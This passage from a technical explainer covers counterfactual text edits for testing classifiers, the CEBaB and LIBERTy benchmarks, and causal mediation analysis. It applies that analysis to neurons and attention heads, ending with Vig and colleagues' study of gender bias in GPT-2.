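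Researchers who edit texts can test this by using several sets of names with different social class associations, and then other signals, such as membership of a Black students' society or a direct statement of the person's race. If the effects are similar, they can reasonably say that race affects the classifier. If only one set of names has an effect, the conclusion should be about those names. Surveys of people are an imperfect guide to choosing the signals, because a classifier's associations come from its training texts. A name that most people recognise as Black may have been too rare in those texts for the classifier to associate it with anything.

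### Matching the edit to the question

| Question | Edit required | Main assumption | Valid conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did these words change this output? | One edit pair | The model is deterministic and stays the same | The exact change for this text |
| Does it matter that the text mentions the concept? | Remove the concept from many texts | The edited texts are not damaged or bizarre | The average effect of removal in texts like these |
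| Does the concept's value matter? | Switch the value, using several wordings | Different wordings have similar effects | The average effect of the switch in texts like these |
| Does the concept matter apart from its consequences? | Change the concept and keep what it causes | Such a combination is possible | The direct effect |
| Does the concept matter with its consequences? | Change the concept and everything that would follow | The editor knows what would follow | The effect including consequences |
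| Does the output need a feature? | Replace the feature where it is present | The replacement fits the text | How often the feature is necessary |
| Can a feature produce the output? | Add the feature where it is absent | The addition brings in little else | How often the feature is sufficient |
| Do two features back each other up? | Remove them separately and together | Each removal leaves the other feature intact | Whether they are redundant or interact |
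| Does a person's race or gender matter? | Vary several signals, such as names | The signals indicate the category, on a stated view of what belongs to it | The effect of those signals, and of the category if they agree |
| Does the model decide by this concept? | Change the concept in many ways, then change other concepts while keeping it fixed | The tests cover the plausible alternatives | The concept largely determines the output in texts like these |

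## How well do explanation methods predict what real edits do?

Explanation methods such as CausaLM estimate the effect of an edit without using the edited text. A collection of edit pairs makes it possible to check these estimates:

1. Run the model on both versions of a text and subtract the outputs to get the true change.
2. Give the explanation method the original text and, if the method can use it, the intended change, such as "food from positive to negative".
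3. Compare the predicted change with the true one.

### Scoring a predicted effect

A classifier with several categories outputs a probability for each, so the causal concept effect for one text is a list of changes in probability, one for each category. Abraham and colleagues call this list the individual causal concept effect.

A method's error is the distance between the true and predicted effects, averaged over all edit pairs. CEBaB uses three distances:

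- The cosine distance compares directions only. It is 0 if the two effects point the same way, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are opposite.
- The norm difference compares sizes only. The size, or norm, of an effect is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- The L2 distance is the size of the difference between the two effects, so it depends on both direction and size.

Suppose a classifier gives a review the probabilities 0.1 (negative), 0.3 (neutral) and 0.6 (positive), and gives the edited version 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The true effect is (+0.4, 0, −0.4), which has a size of 0.57. Three methods might predict:

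| Predicted effect | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.2, 0, −0.2) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| (+0.4, −0.4, 0) | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0 |
| (−0.4, 0, +0.4) | 2 | 1.13 | 0 |

The last prediction gets the direction of the change exactly backwards but has a perfect norm difference. A method that always predicted no change would have an L2 distance of 0.57 here, as good as the second prediction.

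In theory, the true effect is an average over all the texts the writer might have produced had the concept been different. CEBaB uses a single edited text in place of that average. Since Kaushik and colleagues found that two people rarely edit a review the same way, even an ideal method would have some error.

### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB from 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers rewrote the reviews as if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been good, bad or not worth mentioning, and everything else had been the same, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the intended one.

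The researchers then trained BERT to predict the star rating, using only one version of each review so that it could not learn from the edits themselves. Changing an aspect from negative to positive had these average effects, in stars:

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT was close to people on food and noise but reacted about 40% more strongly to service and ambiance.

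### A simple baseline beats CausaLM

Abraham and colleagues compared six published methods, including CausaLM, INLP and CONEXP, with a baseline that finds another review with the right labels. Suppose a review praises the food and decor but complains about the waiter, and we want to know how the rating would change if the service had been good. The baseline uses classifiers to label the review on four aspects, including service. It changes the service label to positive and picks a real review that has the resulting labels but may describe a different restaurant and meal. It then subtracts the model's output for the original review from the model's output for the new one.

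This baseline did best overall. INLP and S-Learner were the only other methods to reach the best score on any of the three distances. S-Learner fits a simple classifier that predicts the model's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label.

The baseline still predicted poorly. When Gat and colleagues later used it to explain BERT, its L2 error was 0.81, compared with 0.96 when they used a randomly chosen review that had the new value of the concept.

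The comparison put CausaLM at a disadvantage. CausaLM estimates only the effect of removing a concept, so its prediction is the same whether an edit changes a review's opinion of the food from negative to positive or removes any mention of the food. Of the 9,768 edit pairs in CEBaB, 39% switch an aspect between negative and positive. CausaLM also predicts without the direction of the change or the aspect labels, both of which the baseline and S-Learner use.

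However, INLP has the same limits and still tied for the best cosine distance. Abraham and colleagues suggest that INLP did better because it alters the original model's representations, while CausaLM trains a new model. This fits the earlier evidence that differences between separately trained classifiers distort CausaLM's estimates.

### Training a model to predict the effects of edits

None of these methods learned from CEBaB's edited reviews, but *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) used them as training data. A causal proxy model starts as a copy of the model under study. It learns to match the original model's output on ordinary reviews and, when given a review with a desired change, to match the original model's output on the edited review.

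The two versions of the proxy specify the change differently. One adds a special marker to the review, with a separate marker for each change, such as "food becomes positive". The other reserves a block of numbers in the representation for each aspect. To make the food positive, it copies in the food block from any other review with positive food. During training, this block is the proxy's only source of information about the change, so the proxy has to store the relevant information about food there.

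The researchers trained proxies on 19,684 pairs that included human edits. They also tried 74,574 pairs of different reviews that agreed on every aspect except one, which cost nothing to write. These are the errors of the version with markers when explaining BERT:

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result on each distance | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Proxy trained on matched reviews | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
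| Proxy trained on human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

S-Learner's L2 error was still 0.73 after Wu and colleagues added the human edits to its training data, so more text alone does not explain the improvement.

They also used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to write the edited reviews, and ran the original model on them. When the prompt included human edits as examples, this worked nearly as well as the proxies, and sometimes better. For a classifier built on GPT-2, using GPT-3's rewrites gave an L2 error of 0.43, compared with 0.41 for the proxy with reserved blocks.

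A proxy can also replace the model it explains. The replacement is more predictable, but it no longer explains the original model. The proxy for the GPT-2 classifier predicted ratings slightly better than the classifier did. Its L2 error was 0.41 when it predicted the effects of edits on the classifier's output and 0.36 when it predicted their effects on its own.

### Rewriting a text or finding a similar one

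Gat and colleagues compared these two strategies on CEBaB. For rewriting, they used ChatGPT and T5, a smaller model they had trained on human edits. For matching, they trained a network to represent texts so that a review's best match would be the text closest to it. Training moved a review's representation closer to those of ChatGPT's rewrites of it and other reviews with the right labels, and further from those of rewrites that had changed the wrong aspect and reviews with the wrong labels.

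They used each method on five models, from a small version of BERT to Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. These errors are averages over the models and the three distances:

| Method | One text | Average of ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Trained matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
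| Matching on labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting was much more accurate than matching. Averaging over ten texts helped every method, because the quirks of individual texts partly cancel out. Averaging over ten random reviews was more accurate than using one review with matching labels.

Trained matching's errors came mainly from a lack of good candidates. When the researchers added the human edits to the pool of candidates, the method's error fell to 0.09, so it could select a good match when one was available. Matching can also be up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting with a language model.

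#### Getting the order right

Some explanation methods give scores on an arbitrary scale, so the difference between a score and the true effect means little. Gat and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, order-faithfulness. A method is order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger average effect on the model. An employer might want to know whether gender affects a hiring model more than experience does, without needing the exact size of either effect.

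A method using approximate counterfactual texts is provably order-faithful if the model's average output is the same for the approximate texts as for the true ones. Poor rewrites may not meet this condition.

They also prove that a method relying only on correlations in the observed data cannot be order-faithful in every case. The proof adds an unrecorded confounder that reverses the order of two concepts' effects on a model without changing the observed data. Since the method gives the same ranking with either order, the ranking must be wrong in at least one case.

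### Switching the value in a representation

Lemberger and Saillenfest tested their switched representations on CEBaB and on EEEC+, their extended version of Feder and colleagues' template sentences. On EEEC+, they checked whether the classifier predicted the same mood for a switched representation as for the actual edited sentence. For gender, the two predictions matched in 83% of cases when names were unrelated to mood, but in only 72% when the classifier had learned a strong correlation between names and mood. The method was therefore least reliable for individual sentences when the classifier was biased, although its average estimates were closest in that case.

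In the biased cases, the estimated effects on individual sentences correlated strongly with the true effects for most of the data, once the researchers excluded the sentences for which the switched representation was the worst substitute for the real edit. Someone without the edited sentences would not know which sentences to exclude.

On CEBaB, the average effects were roughly right. Changing food from negative to positive raised the rating by an estimated 2.15 stars, compared with 1.83 for the real edits. For service, the figures were 2.02 and 1.36. The estimates for individual reviews were weaker:

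| Method | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Matching on labels | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Switched representations | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

Switching predicted the size of an effect better than matching did, but was hardly better than guessing at the direction.

The method is most useful where good edits are hard to make. Lemberger and Saillenfest applied it to a classifier that predicted people's occupations from their online biographies. They looked at biographies of male interior designers that the classifier labelled correctly after the gender was switched to female. Before the switch, it had labelled 38% of these men as architects.

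### Generating texts from known causes

CEBaB has short texts and only four concepts, and its edits depend on people's guesses about what a reviewer would have written. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the human editors with a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, each of which computes one variable from its causes and a random number called noise. In their model of job applicants, for example, each value has a numerical code, and two of the equations are:

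education = round(0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise)

quality = round(0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + noise)

To create a counterfactual, a program keeps the noise, sets one concept to a new value and recomputes everything that depends on it. Take a white woman between 33 and 44 with medium experience and no volunteering. In the researchers' coding, white is 2, her age group is 1, and gender is 0 for women and 1 for men. With suitable noise values, changing her gender has these consequences:

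| | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Female (0) | Male (1) |
| Education | 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 = 1.4, bachelor's | 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 = 1.8, master's |
| Certificates | 0.15 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.4, none | 0.15 × 3 + 0.1 = 0.55, yes |
| Quality | 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4, not recommended | 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 = 1.0, potential hire |

GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from each set of details. For both the original and the counterfactual, it receives the same template, which fixes the structure of the text, and the same persona, such as a researcher who loves biology and finance. The researchers set GPT-4o to always choose the most likely next word, because random choices could have produced a completely different story for the counterfactual.

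The equations do not need to be true of real applicants. The benchmark tests whether a method can predict how a model reacts to a text, and for that the researchers only need to know how the text came about. They built three datasets, with texts of more than 300 words on average:

| Dataset | Text | Model predicts | Concepts | Edit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection | Online request for medical advice | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Seven symptoms | 932 |
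| CV screening | Personal statement | Applicant's quality, in three grades | Gender, race, age, education, social status, experience, volunteering, certificates | 998 |
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | Gender, race, age, years in nursing, licence, department, seniority | 1,317 |

In the disease data, the disease causes the symptoms, so removing a fever doesn't change the true disease. However, a model given only the text may still change its diagnosis.

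### Matching wins on LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues explained five models, all from 2024 or earlier. They trained the three small ones (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5) on the generated texts and gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. The error in this table is the mean of the three CEBaB distances. The order score is the fraction of the time a method correctly predicts which of two concept changes raises a category's probability more, where guessing would score about 0.5.

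| Method | Error | Order score | Error on DeBERTa | Error on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, DeBERTa trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching on concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Matching on concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching, general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
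| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Erasing the concept (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | – |

The best method represents each text with a DeBERTa network trained to predict the same label as the models under study, then finds the three most similar texts that have the new value of the concept. Its error of 0.16 on DeBERTa is low partly because the matching network and the explained model have nearly the same design and training task. On GPT-4o, the kind of model people now use most, its error was 0.48, only slightly lower than that of the other matching methods.

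Methods that rank concepts for a whole dataset also made mistakes. GPT-4o's judgement of CVs depended most on experience, education and race, in that order. The best matching method put education first, then experience and age, so a user would not have learned that race was among the top three.

Rewriting ranked the effects no better than chance, although it had succeeded on CEBaB. The proof that approximate counterfactual texts give the right ranking evidently does not apply to rewrites like these.

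The comparison was somewhat unfair to rewriting. The researchers averaged three matches for each estimate but describe no such averaging for the rewrites. They also chose a prompt that listed which concepts to keep fixed and which might change as a consequence. They describe this prompt as the best of four, but it came third in their own test on CVs. The best prompt had an error of 0.54 and an order score of 0.58, compared with 0.57 and 0.54 for the chosen prompt. These differences are too small to explain the whole gap.

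### Do large models ignore gender and race?

LIBERTy also measures how strongly each model reacts to a concept by summing the absolute changes in all its predicted probabilities. For models trained on the generated data, Toker and colleagues compare this measure with the concept's true effect on the label. They report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 react less to demographic concepts, and conclude that proprietary models are markedly less sensitive to them, probably because developers trained them to be.

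| Dataset and concept | GPT-4o | Qwen-2.5, trained on the data | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV: gender | 0.208 | 0.361 | 0.369 |
| CV: race | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.636 |
| CV: age | 0.355 | 0.503 | 0.913 |
| CV: education | 0.679 | 0.799 | 1.357 |
| CV: certificates | 0.227 | 0.425 | 0.599 |
| Violence: gender | 0.594 | 1.314 | 1.271 |
| Violence: race | 0.724 | 0.691 | 0.484 |
| Violence: age | 0.300 | 1.045 | 1.154 |
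| Violence: department | 1.203 | 1.308 | 1.232 |

The evidence for this conclusion is thin. GPT-4o is the only proprietary model in the study, and the researchers did not test a version of it from before the training they credit. Certificates also had little effect on GPT-4o, although they are a legitimate reason to prefer an applicant. In the violence data, every concept, including the department, had about the same small effect on Llama 3.1, so the small effects of race and gender do not show that it treats those two differently.

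Race is an exception in the violence data, where GPT-4o reacted to it more strongly than its true effect justifies. GPT-4o may have mostly ignored demographics and responded to the nurse's department, which in the equations depends on race and gender but not on age. That would explain why it reacted very strongly to the department, fairly strongly to race and gender, and weakly to age.

These figures are therefore total effects, which include the effects of other details that change as a result of changing the concept. A test for discrimination would also need versions that change only the nurse's stated race and keep the department the same.

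### Should a person or a language model write the ground truth?

LIBERTy's texts are written by GPT-4o, which can produce thousands of long texts cheaply. The researchers know every cause behind each text, whereas human editors have to guess how one change would affect everything else. GPT-4o writes both versions of each text, so systematic differences between human and machine writing cannot distort the measurement of the true effect.

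But the model's habits and stereotypes then become part of the ground truth. In one LIBERTy pair, an applicant's social background changes from low to medium. The new statement adds that she has led teams and increased client engagement, although her education and years of experience are the same. LIBERTy counts these additions as part of the counterfactual because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the text. A reader who wants to know how a hiring model reacts to social background would call them off-target changes. No explanation method could be used to predict them from the original text, so they raise every method's error.

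Gat and colleagues had used GPT-4 in a similar way to build a test from tweets about topics such as abortion and feminism. They asked it to rewrite the tweets as if people of a different age, gender or job had written them. One tweet by a supposed teenage girl began "OMG, like", and when GPT-4 changed the writer to a farmer, the tweet mentioned being out in the fields. Such tweets are caricatures, so a classifier's reaction to them shows how it treats caricatures. ChatGPT's rewrites predicted the effects best on this test too, with an error of 0.39 compared with 0.59 for trained matching. This may be partly because ChatGPT and GPT-4 share stereotypes.

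Thirteen annotators read samples of the machine-written texts in LIBERTy and found 94.2% of the intended concept values in them, but only 84.7% in the CVs. They rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly one text was the counterfactual of the other. A pair can score well even if one text has an extra achievement, since both versions may be believable.

Toker and colleagues argue that rewriting succeeded on CEBaB because language models edit as people do, changing as little as possible. On this view, CEBaB tests how well a method imitates human editors. A similar objection applies to LIBERTy. There, the matching methods choose among texts that GPT-4o wrote from the same equations, while Gemini's rewrites introduce another model's style. In RATE, Reber and colleagues handled this difference in style by comparing two rewrites, which might have helped on LIBERTy too.

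The two benchmarks also differ in text length and number of concepts, so their results do not show which strategy would work better on other texts, such as real job applications. An employer could find out by paying people to edit a sample of its applications and testing both strategies on the edits.

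## How is an edit's effect divided into direct and indirect parts?

If an edit lowers a classifier's score by 0.86, we can't tell from the scores alone whether it worked through a few neurons or most of the network. Causal mediation analysis divides an effect into the part that passes through a chosen component, called the mediator, and the part that doesn't. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences developed it to study people, where a mediator might be a habit or a symptom.

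Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) illustrates the distinction with a drug that gives some patients headaches. These patients take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug influences recovery directly and through the aspirin, and an ordinary trial measures the two effects together. The combined effect is enough to decide whether to prescribe the drug, but a manufacturer that wants to remove the headaches needs to know how well the drug would work if it no longer led patients to take more aspirin.

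### Where the definitions come from

For decades, researchers answered such questions with linear equations:

mediator = α · treatment + other causes

outcome = β · treatment + γ · mediator + other causes

The direct effect is β, the indirect effect is α · γ, and the total effect is their sum. The psychologists Baron and Kenny made this approach standard in 1986, and it is still the most widely used, according to *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026). It assumes that the treatment has the same direct effect at every value of the mediator. For example, a single β cannot describe the direct effect of a drug that works only in patients who take aspirin.

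Robins and Greenland removed this restriction in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992). They defined a "pure direct effect", the effect the treatment would have if it did not influence the mediator, and showed that experiments on people cannot measure it without special assumptions. Pearl wrote in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014) that researchers abandoned the idea for nine years, until his 2001 paper gave conditions for estimating it. Pearl kept the definition but called the effect "natural" instead of "pure", as Robins and Richardson note in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (2010).

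### Four effects and one example

Let x be 0 for the original text and 1 for the edited text, and let z be the mediator, for instance the activation of one neuron. Write z(0) and z(1) for the mediator's values on the two texts, and y(x, z) for the output when both are set. The four effects are:

- **Total effect:** the whole change in the output, by whatever path. TE = y(1, z(1)) − y(0, z(0))
- **Natural direct effect:** the change caused by the edit while the mediator keeps its original value. NDE = y(1, z(0)) − y(0, z(0))
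- **Natural indirect effect:** the change caused by giving the mediator the value it would have after the edit, while the text stays unedited. NIE = y(0, z(1)) − y(0, z(0))
- **Controlled direct effect:** the change caused by the edit while the mediator is fixed at some value m that the researcher chooses. CDE(m) = y(1, m) − y(0, m)

For a collection of texts, each effect is the average over the texts.

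Suppose a very small network computes y = 1 + 2x + 3z + 4xz, and the neuron z simply follows the edit, so that z = x. Setting x and z separately gives four outputs:

| | z = 0 | z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original text (x = 0) | 1 | 4 |
| Edited text (x = 1) | 3 | 10 |

The edit normally takes the output from 1 to 10, so the total effect is 9. With the neuron held at 0, the edit takes the output from 1 to 3, a natural direct effect of 2. Changing only the neuron takes the output from 1 to 4, a natural indirect effect of 3.

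The controlled direct effect is 2 if the neuron is fixed at 0 and 6 if it is fixed at 1. In the 2001 paper, Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only with aspirin. The controlled direct effect of the drug is therefore zero if aspirin intake is fixed at none, but not if the patient is made to take aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because it keeps aspirin intake at its untreated level, which is none. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding a mediator constant cannot block the direct path.

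### The missing 4

The direct effect of 2 and the indirect effect of 3 add up to 5, but the total effect is 9. The missing 4 is an interaction between the edit and the neuron, from the term 4xz, which contributes only when the text is edited and the neuron is on. Without that term, the four outputs would be 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the total effect would be 5, the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

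An exact formula that allows for interaction uses the indirect effect of the reverse change, from the edited text back to the original:

TE = NDE − NIE(reverse)

For the reverse change, the text stays edited and the neuron goes back from 1 to 0. The output falls from 10 to 3, so the reverse indirect effect is −7. Subtracting this from the direct effect of 2 gives the total effect, 2 − (−7) = 9.

Some researchers, including Andrews and Didelez (2020) in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, drop the minus sign and call 7 the indirect effect, which guarantees that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Pearl objects that the two effects then no longer describe the same change, since one starts from the original text and the other from the edited one. Both numbers are informative. The neuron can produce 3 of the 9 units without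 the edit, but 7 disappear if it cannot respond to the edit. A study that reports only "the indirect effect" should therefore state which one it measured.

The missing 4 is called the mediated interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives its formula, which here is 10 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 4. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that it can be medically important, although they say statisticians often treat it as a nuisance.

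The interaction between the direct and indirect paths can even be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins and then works with them to attack the disease. Neither has any effect on the disease without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works.

Here are five formulas for the small network. In each case z = x, and the edit changes the output from 1 to 10.

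| Formula for the output | Direct | Indirect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 9x | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 + 9z | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 + 9xz | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 + 9x + 9z − 9xz | 9 | 9 | −9 |
| 1 + 2x + 3z + 4xz | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Editing the text alone cannot distinguish these networks. The third network works like the drug and its proteins. In the fourth, either path alone produces the full effect, as with the earlier classifier that needed only one of the words "lovely" and "recommend", so the direct and indirect parts add up to twice the total effect.

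*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), which measures natural indirect effects in language models, describes the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. This is true for the first two networks but not the other three.

### Why mediation is hard to measure in people

In the 2014 article, Pearl works through an invented trial in which students enter a training programme at random. The mediator is whether a student does more than three hours of homework a week. Of the students in the programme, 75% do, compared with 40% of the others. These are the pass rates in the exam:

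| | Little homework | More than three hours |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 20% | 30% |
| Programme | 40% | 80% |

The programme raises the overall pass rate from 24% to 70%, a total effect of 46 percentage points. The estimated direct effect weights the programme's benefit at each level of homework by how common that level is among students outside the programme:

NDE = 0.6 × (40 − 20) + 0.4 × (80 − 30) = 32 points

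The estimated indirect effect is the increase in homework multiplied by the benefit of homework outside the programme, 0.35 × (30 − 20) = 3.5 points. The increase in homework alone would therefore produce about 8% of the improvement, but about 30% of the improvement would be lost if the programme could not increase homework.

These estimates are correct only if nothing else influences both homework and exam results. Randomising the programme does not ensure this, because students still choose how much homework to do. If abler students study more, the difference between the two columns mixes the effect of homework with the effect of ability. A researcher could assign homework at random too, but this would measure only controlled direct effects.

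Another problem is that the natural direct effect depends on each student's result in the programme after doing the amount of homework they would have done outside it. Nobody can observe that amount for a student who is in the programme. The calculation above avoids this problem by assuming that, at any given amount of homework, a student's result in the programme is statistically independent of how much homework they would have done outside it. Andrews and Didelez call this cross-world independence assumption impossible to verify, even in principle, without other assumptions that are just as problematic.

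They use knee surgery to illustrate how it could fail. Surgery's effect on quality of life may run partly through walking speed. Suppose a gene slows people who have not had surgery and causes scarring in those who have. The new joint removes the gene's effect on walking, so the gene never influences both walking speed and scarring under the same treatment. It is therefore not a confounder in the usual sense, and a trial could still measure the total effect correctly. But the people who would walk slowly without surgery are also those who would scar after it. If scarring lowers quality of life more for slow walkers, the standard formula gives the wrong direct effect.

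Andrews and Didelez give a formula for the range of direct effects that are possible without this assumption. With Pearl's numbers for the homework example, the range is −4 to 56 points, so the data alone do not show whether the direct effect is positive.

Some philosophers and statisticians conclude that such a quantity is not scientific because, as Robins and Richardson describe the argument, no experiment on the treatment, mediator and outcome could refute a claim about it. Pearl considers the assumption not much different from the assumptions about confounding that researchers make routinely. Robins and Richardson try to reconcile the two sides by showing that the natural direct effect can match a real experiment if there are more variables to intervene on. Such an experiment would be possible with a version of the drug that treats the disease in the same way but causes no headaches.

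### Why a network makes it easy

The quantity that nobody can observe in a student takes one extra run in a neural network. Vig and colleagues treat neurons and attention heads as mediators and apply Pearl's definitions to them. The procedure has four runs:

1. Run the model on the original text and record the output and the mediator's value.
2. Run it on the edited text and record both again. The difference between the two outputs is the total effect.
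3. Run it on the edited text, but overwrite the mediator with its value from the original text. The change from the first output is the natural direct effect.
4. Run it on the original text, but overwrite the mediator with its value from the edited text. The change from the first output is the natural indirect effect.

The last two runs are forms of activation patching, in which a model runs on one input with some internal values replaced by those from another input. For the small network, the four outputs are 1, 10, 3 and 4. The third run uses the edited text with the mediator value from the unedited text, a combination that no trial on people can create.

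Overwriting the mediator while the text stays fixed also avoids confounding between the mediator and the output, because the text no longer determines the mediator's value. The researcher does not need the cross-world assumption either, because the first run gives the mediator's original value for each text.

The analysis takes a modest amount of compute for small models. Testing each of the 144 attention heads in the smallest standard version of GPT-2 takes two shared runs plus two per head, or 290 runs for each edit pair.

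### Choosing the mediator

The division into direct and indirect effects depends on which component the researcher chooses as the mediator. A direct effect does not pass through that component, though it may pass through many others.

Suppose the small network has a second neuron, w, that also follows the edit, and the output is 1 + 2w + 3z + 4wz. The edit still raises the output from 1 to 10, but each choice of mediator divides the effect differently:

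| Mediator | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron z | 2 | 3 |
| Neuron w | 3 | 2 |
| Both neurons | 0 | 9 |

As Vig and colleagues point out, the direct effect is zero by definition if the mediator consists of all the neurons. Finding no direct effect in that case reveals nothing about the network.

The indirect effects of different components can overlap. If an edit switches on one neuron, which switches on a second, and the second raises the output by 9, each neuron has an indirect effect of 9. Adding these gives 18, twice the edit's total effect.

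### Combinations that may never occur

In the small network, z always equals x unless someone intervenes. The outputs 3 and 4, which separate the direct effect from the indirect one, therefore come from states that the network never enters in normal use. Training adjusts a network's behaviour only in states that occur during training, so its output in other states may be accidental.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. A developer who plans to disable a neuron will create such states deliberately and needs to know how the network behaves in them. Someone who wants to predict the classifier's scores on real reviews can rely on the total effect. To support a claim about how the network normally works, it helps to look for unedited texts that produce a similar combination of values and check whether their outputs are similar too.

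### What the edit changed

Mediation analysis divides the effect of everything the edit changed, including unintended changes. If the word that replaces "lovely" is also rarer, a neuron that responds only to rare words could have a large indirect effect and be mistaken for one that carries information about praise. Replacing "lovely" with a compliment as rare as the first replacement would expose the mistake, because the neuron's indirect effect would stay about the same even though the text still contains praise.

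## What did Vig and colleagues find about gender bias?

In 2020, Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis to find which parts of GPT-2 make it associate occupations with men or women. They studied predictions of the next word rather than the labels a classifier gives to whole texts, but the procedure is the same for both.

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" a probability of 3.1%. The researchers measure bias by dividing the probability of the anti-stereotypical word by that of the stereotypical one:

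y = p(he) / p(she) = 3.1 / 22.4 ≈ 0.14

A ratio of 1 would mean that the model has no preference, and a ratio below 1 means that it follows the stereotype. The researchers then replace "nurse" with "man". The probability of "he" rises to 31.5%, that of "she" falls to 2.4%, and the ratio becomes 13.1. They define the total effect as the change in the ratio divided by its original value, because the ratios vary greatly from prompt to prompt:

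TE = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

### Two edits and three sets of prompts

The edit in this example, set-gender, replaces an occupation with a word for a person of the gender opposite to the occupation's stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". The researchers combined 17 templates, such as "The ___ cried because", with 169 occupations to make 2,873 prompts, called the Professions dataset. The mediators are the neurons in the representation of the occupation word.

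The other edit, swap-gender, changes a pronoun. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse, and "was screaming" fits the farmer. A model that links "she" with the nurse will give "was caring" a higher probability, and changing "she" to "he" will make "was screaming" relatively more likely. The prompts for this edit come from two collections for testing gender bias, Winobias (160 prompts in the main experiments) and Winogender (44).

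The mediators for swap-gender are attention heads. Each head computes weights that determine how much information the pronoun's representation takes from each earlier word. The researchers replaced one head's weights with those from the edited prompt and recorded how the ratio changed. They did the same for all heads at once, and for groups built by adding heads one at a time, each time choosing the head that most increased the group's effect.

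### Total effects by model size

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 82 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

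The effects are tiny in a network with random weights, so they come from training. On Winobias, they mostly grow with model size. On the Professions prompts, there is no steady trend, although the largest model has by far the largest effect. The effects on the Professions prompts correlate moderately (0.35 to 0.45, on a logarithmic scale) with people's ratings of how strongly each occupation is associated with one gender.

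The effects in the Winobias and Winogender columns are overstated because, for each model, Vig and colleagues left out every prompt on which the edit moved the ratio in the unexpected direction, along with the weakest quarter of the rest. This kept 87 of the 160 Winobias prompts for GPT-2 small. With all the prompts included, GPT-2 small's average effect falls from 0.25 to 0.12, and DistilGPT-2's falls from 0.12 to 0.01. Even pure noise has a positive average after such a filter, which probably explains much of the random network's 0.07. Larger models still tend to show larger effects without the filter, with GPT-2 XL averaging 0.66.

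### A few heads and neurons match the whole effect

In GPT-2 small, replacing the weights of 10 of the 144 attention heads had as large an effect on Winobias as replacing all of them. The first six heads chosen were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the network. Of the three heads with the largest individual effects, one attends from the pronoun to the person who fits the stereotype, another to the words just after that person, and the third to the other person.

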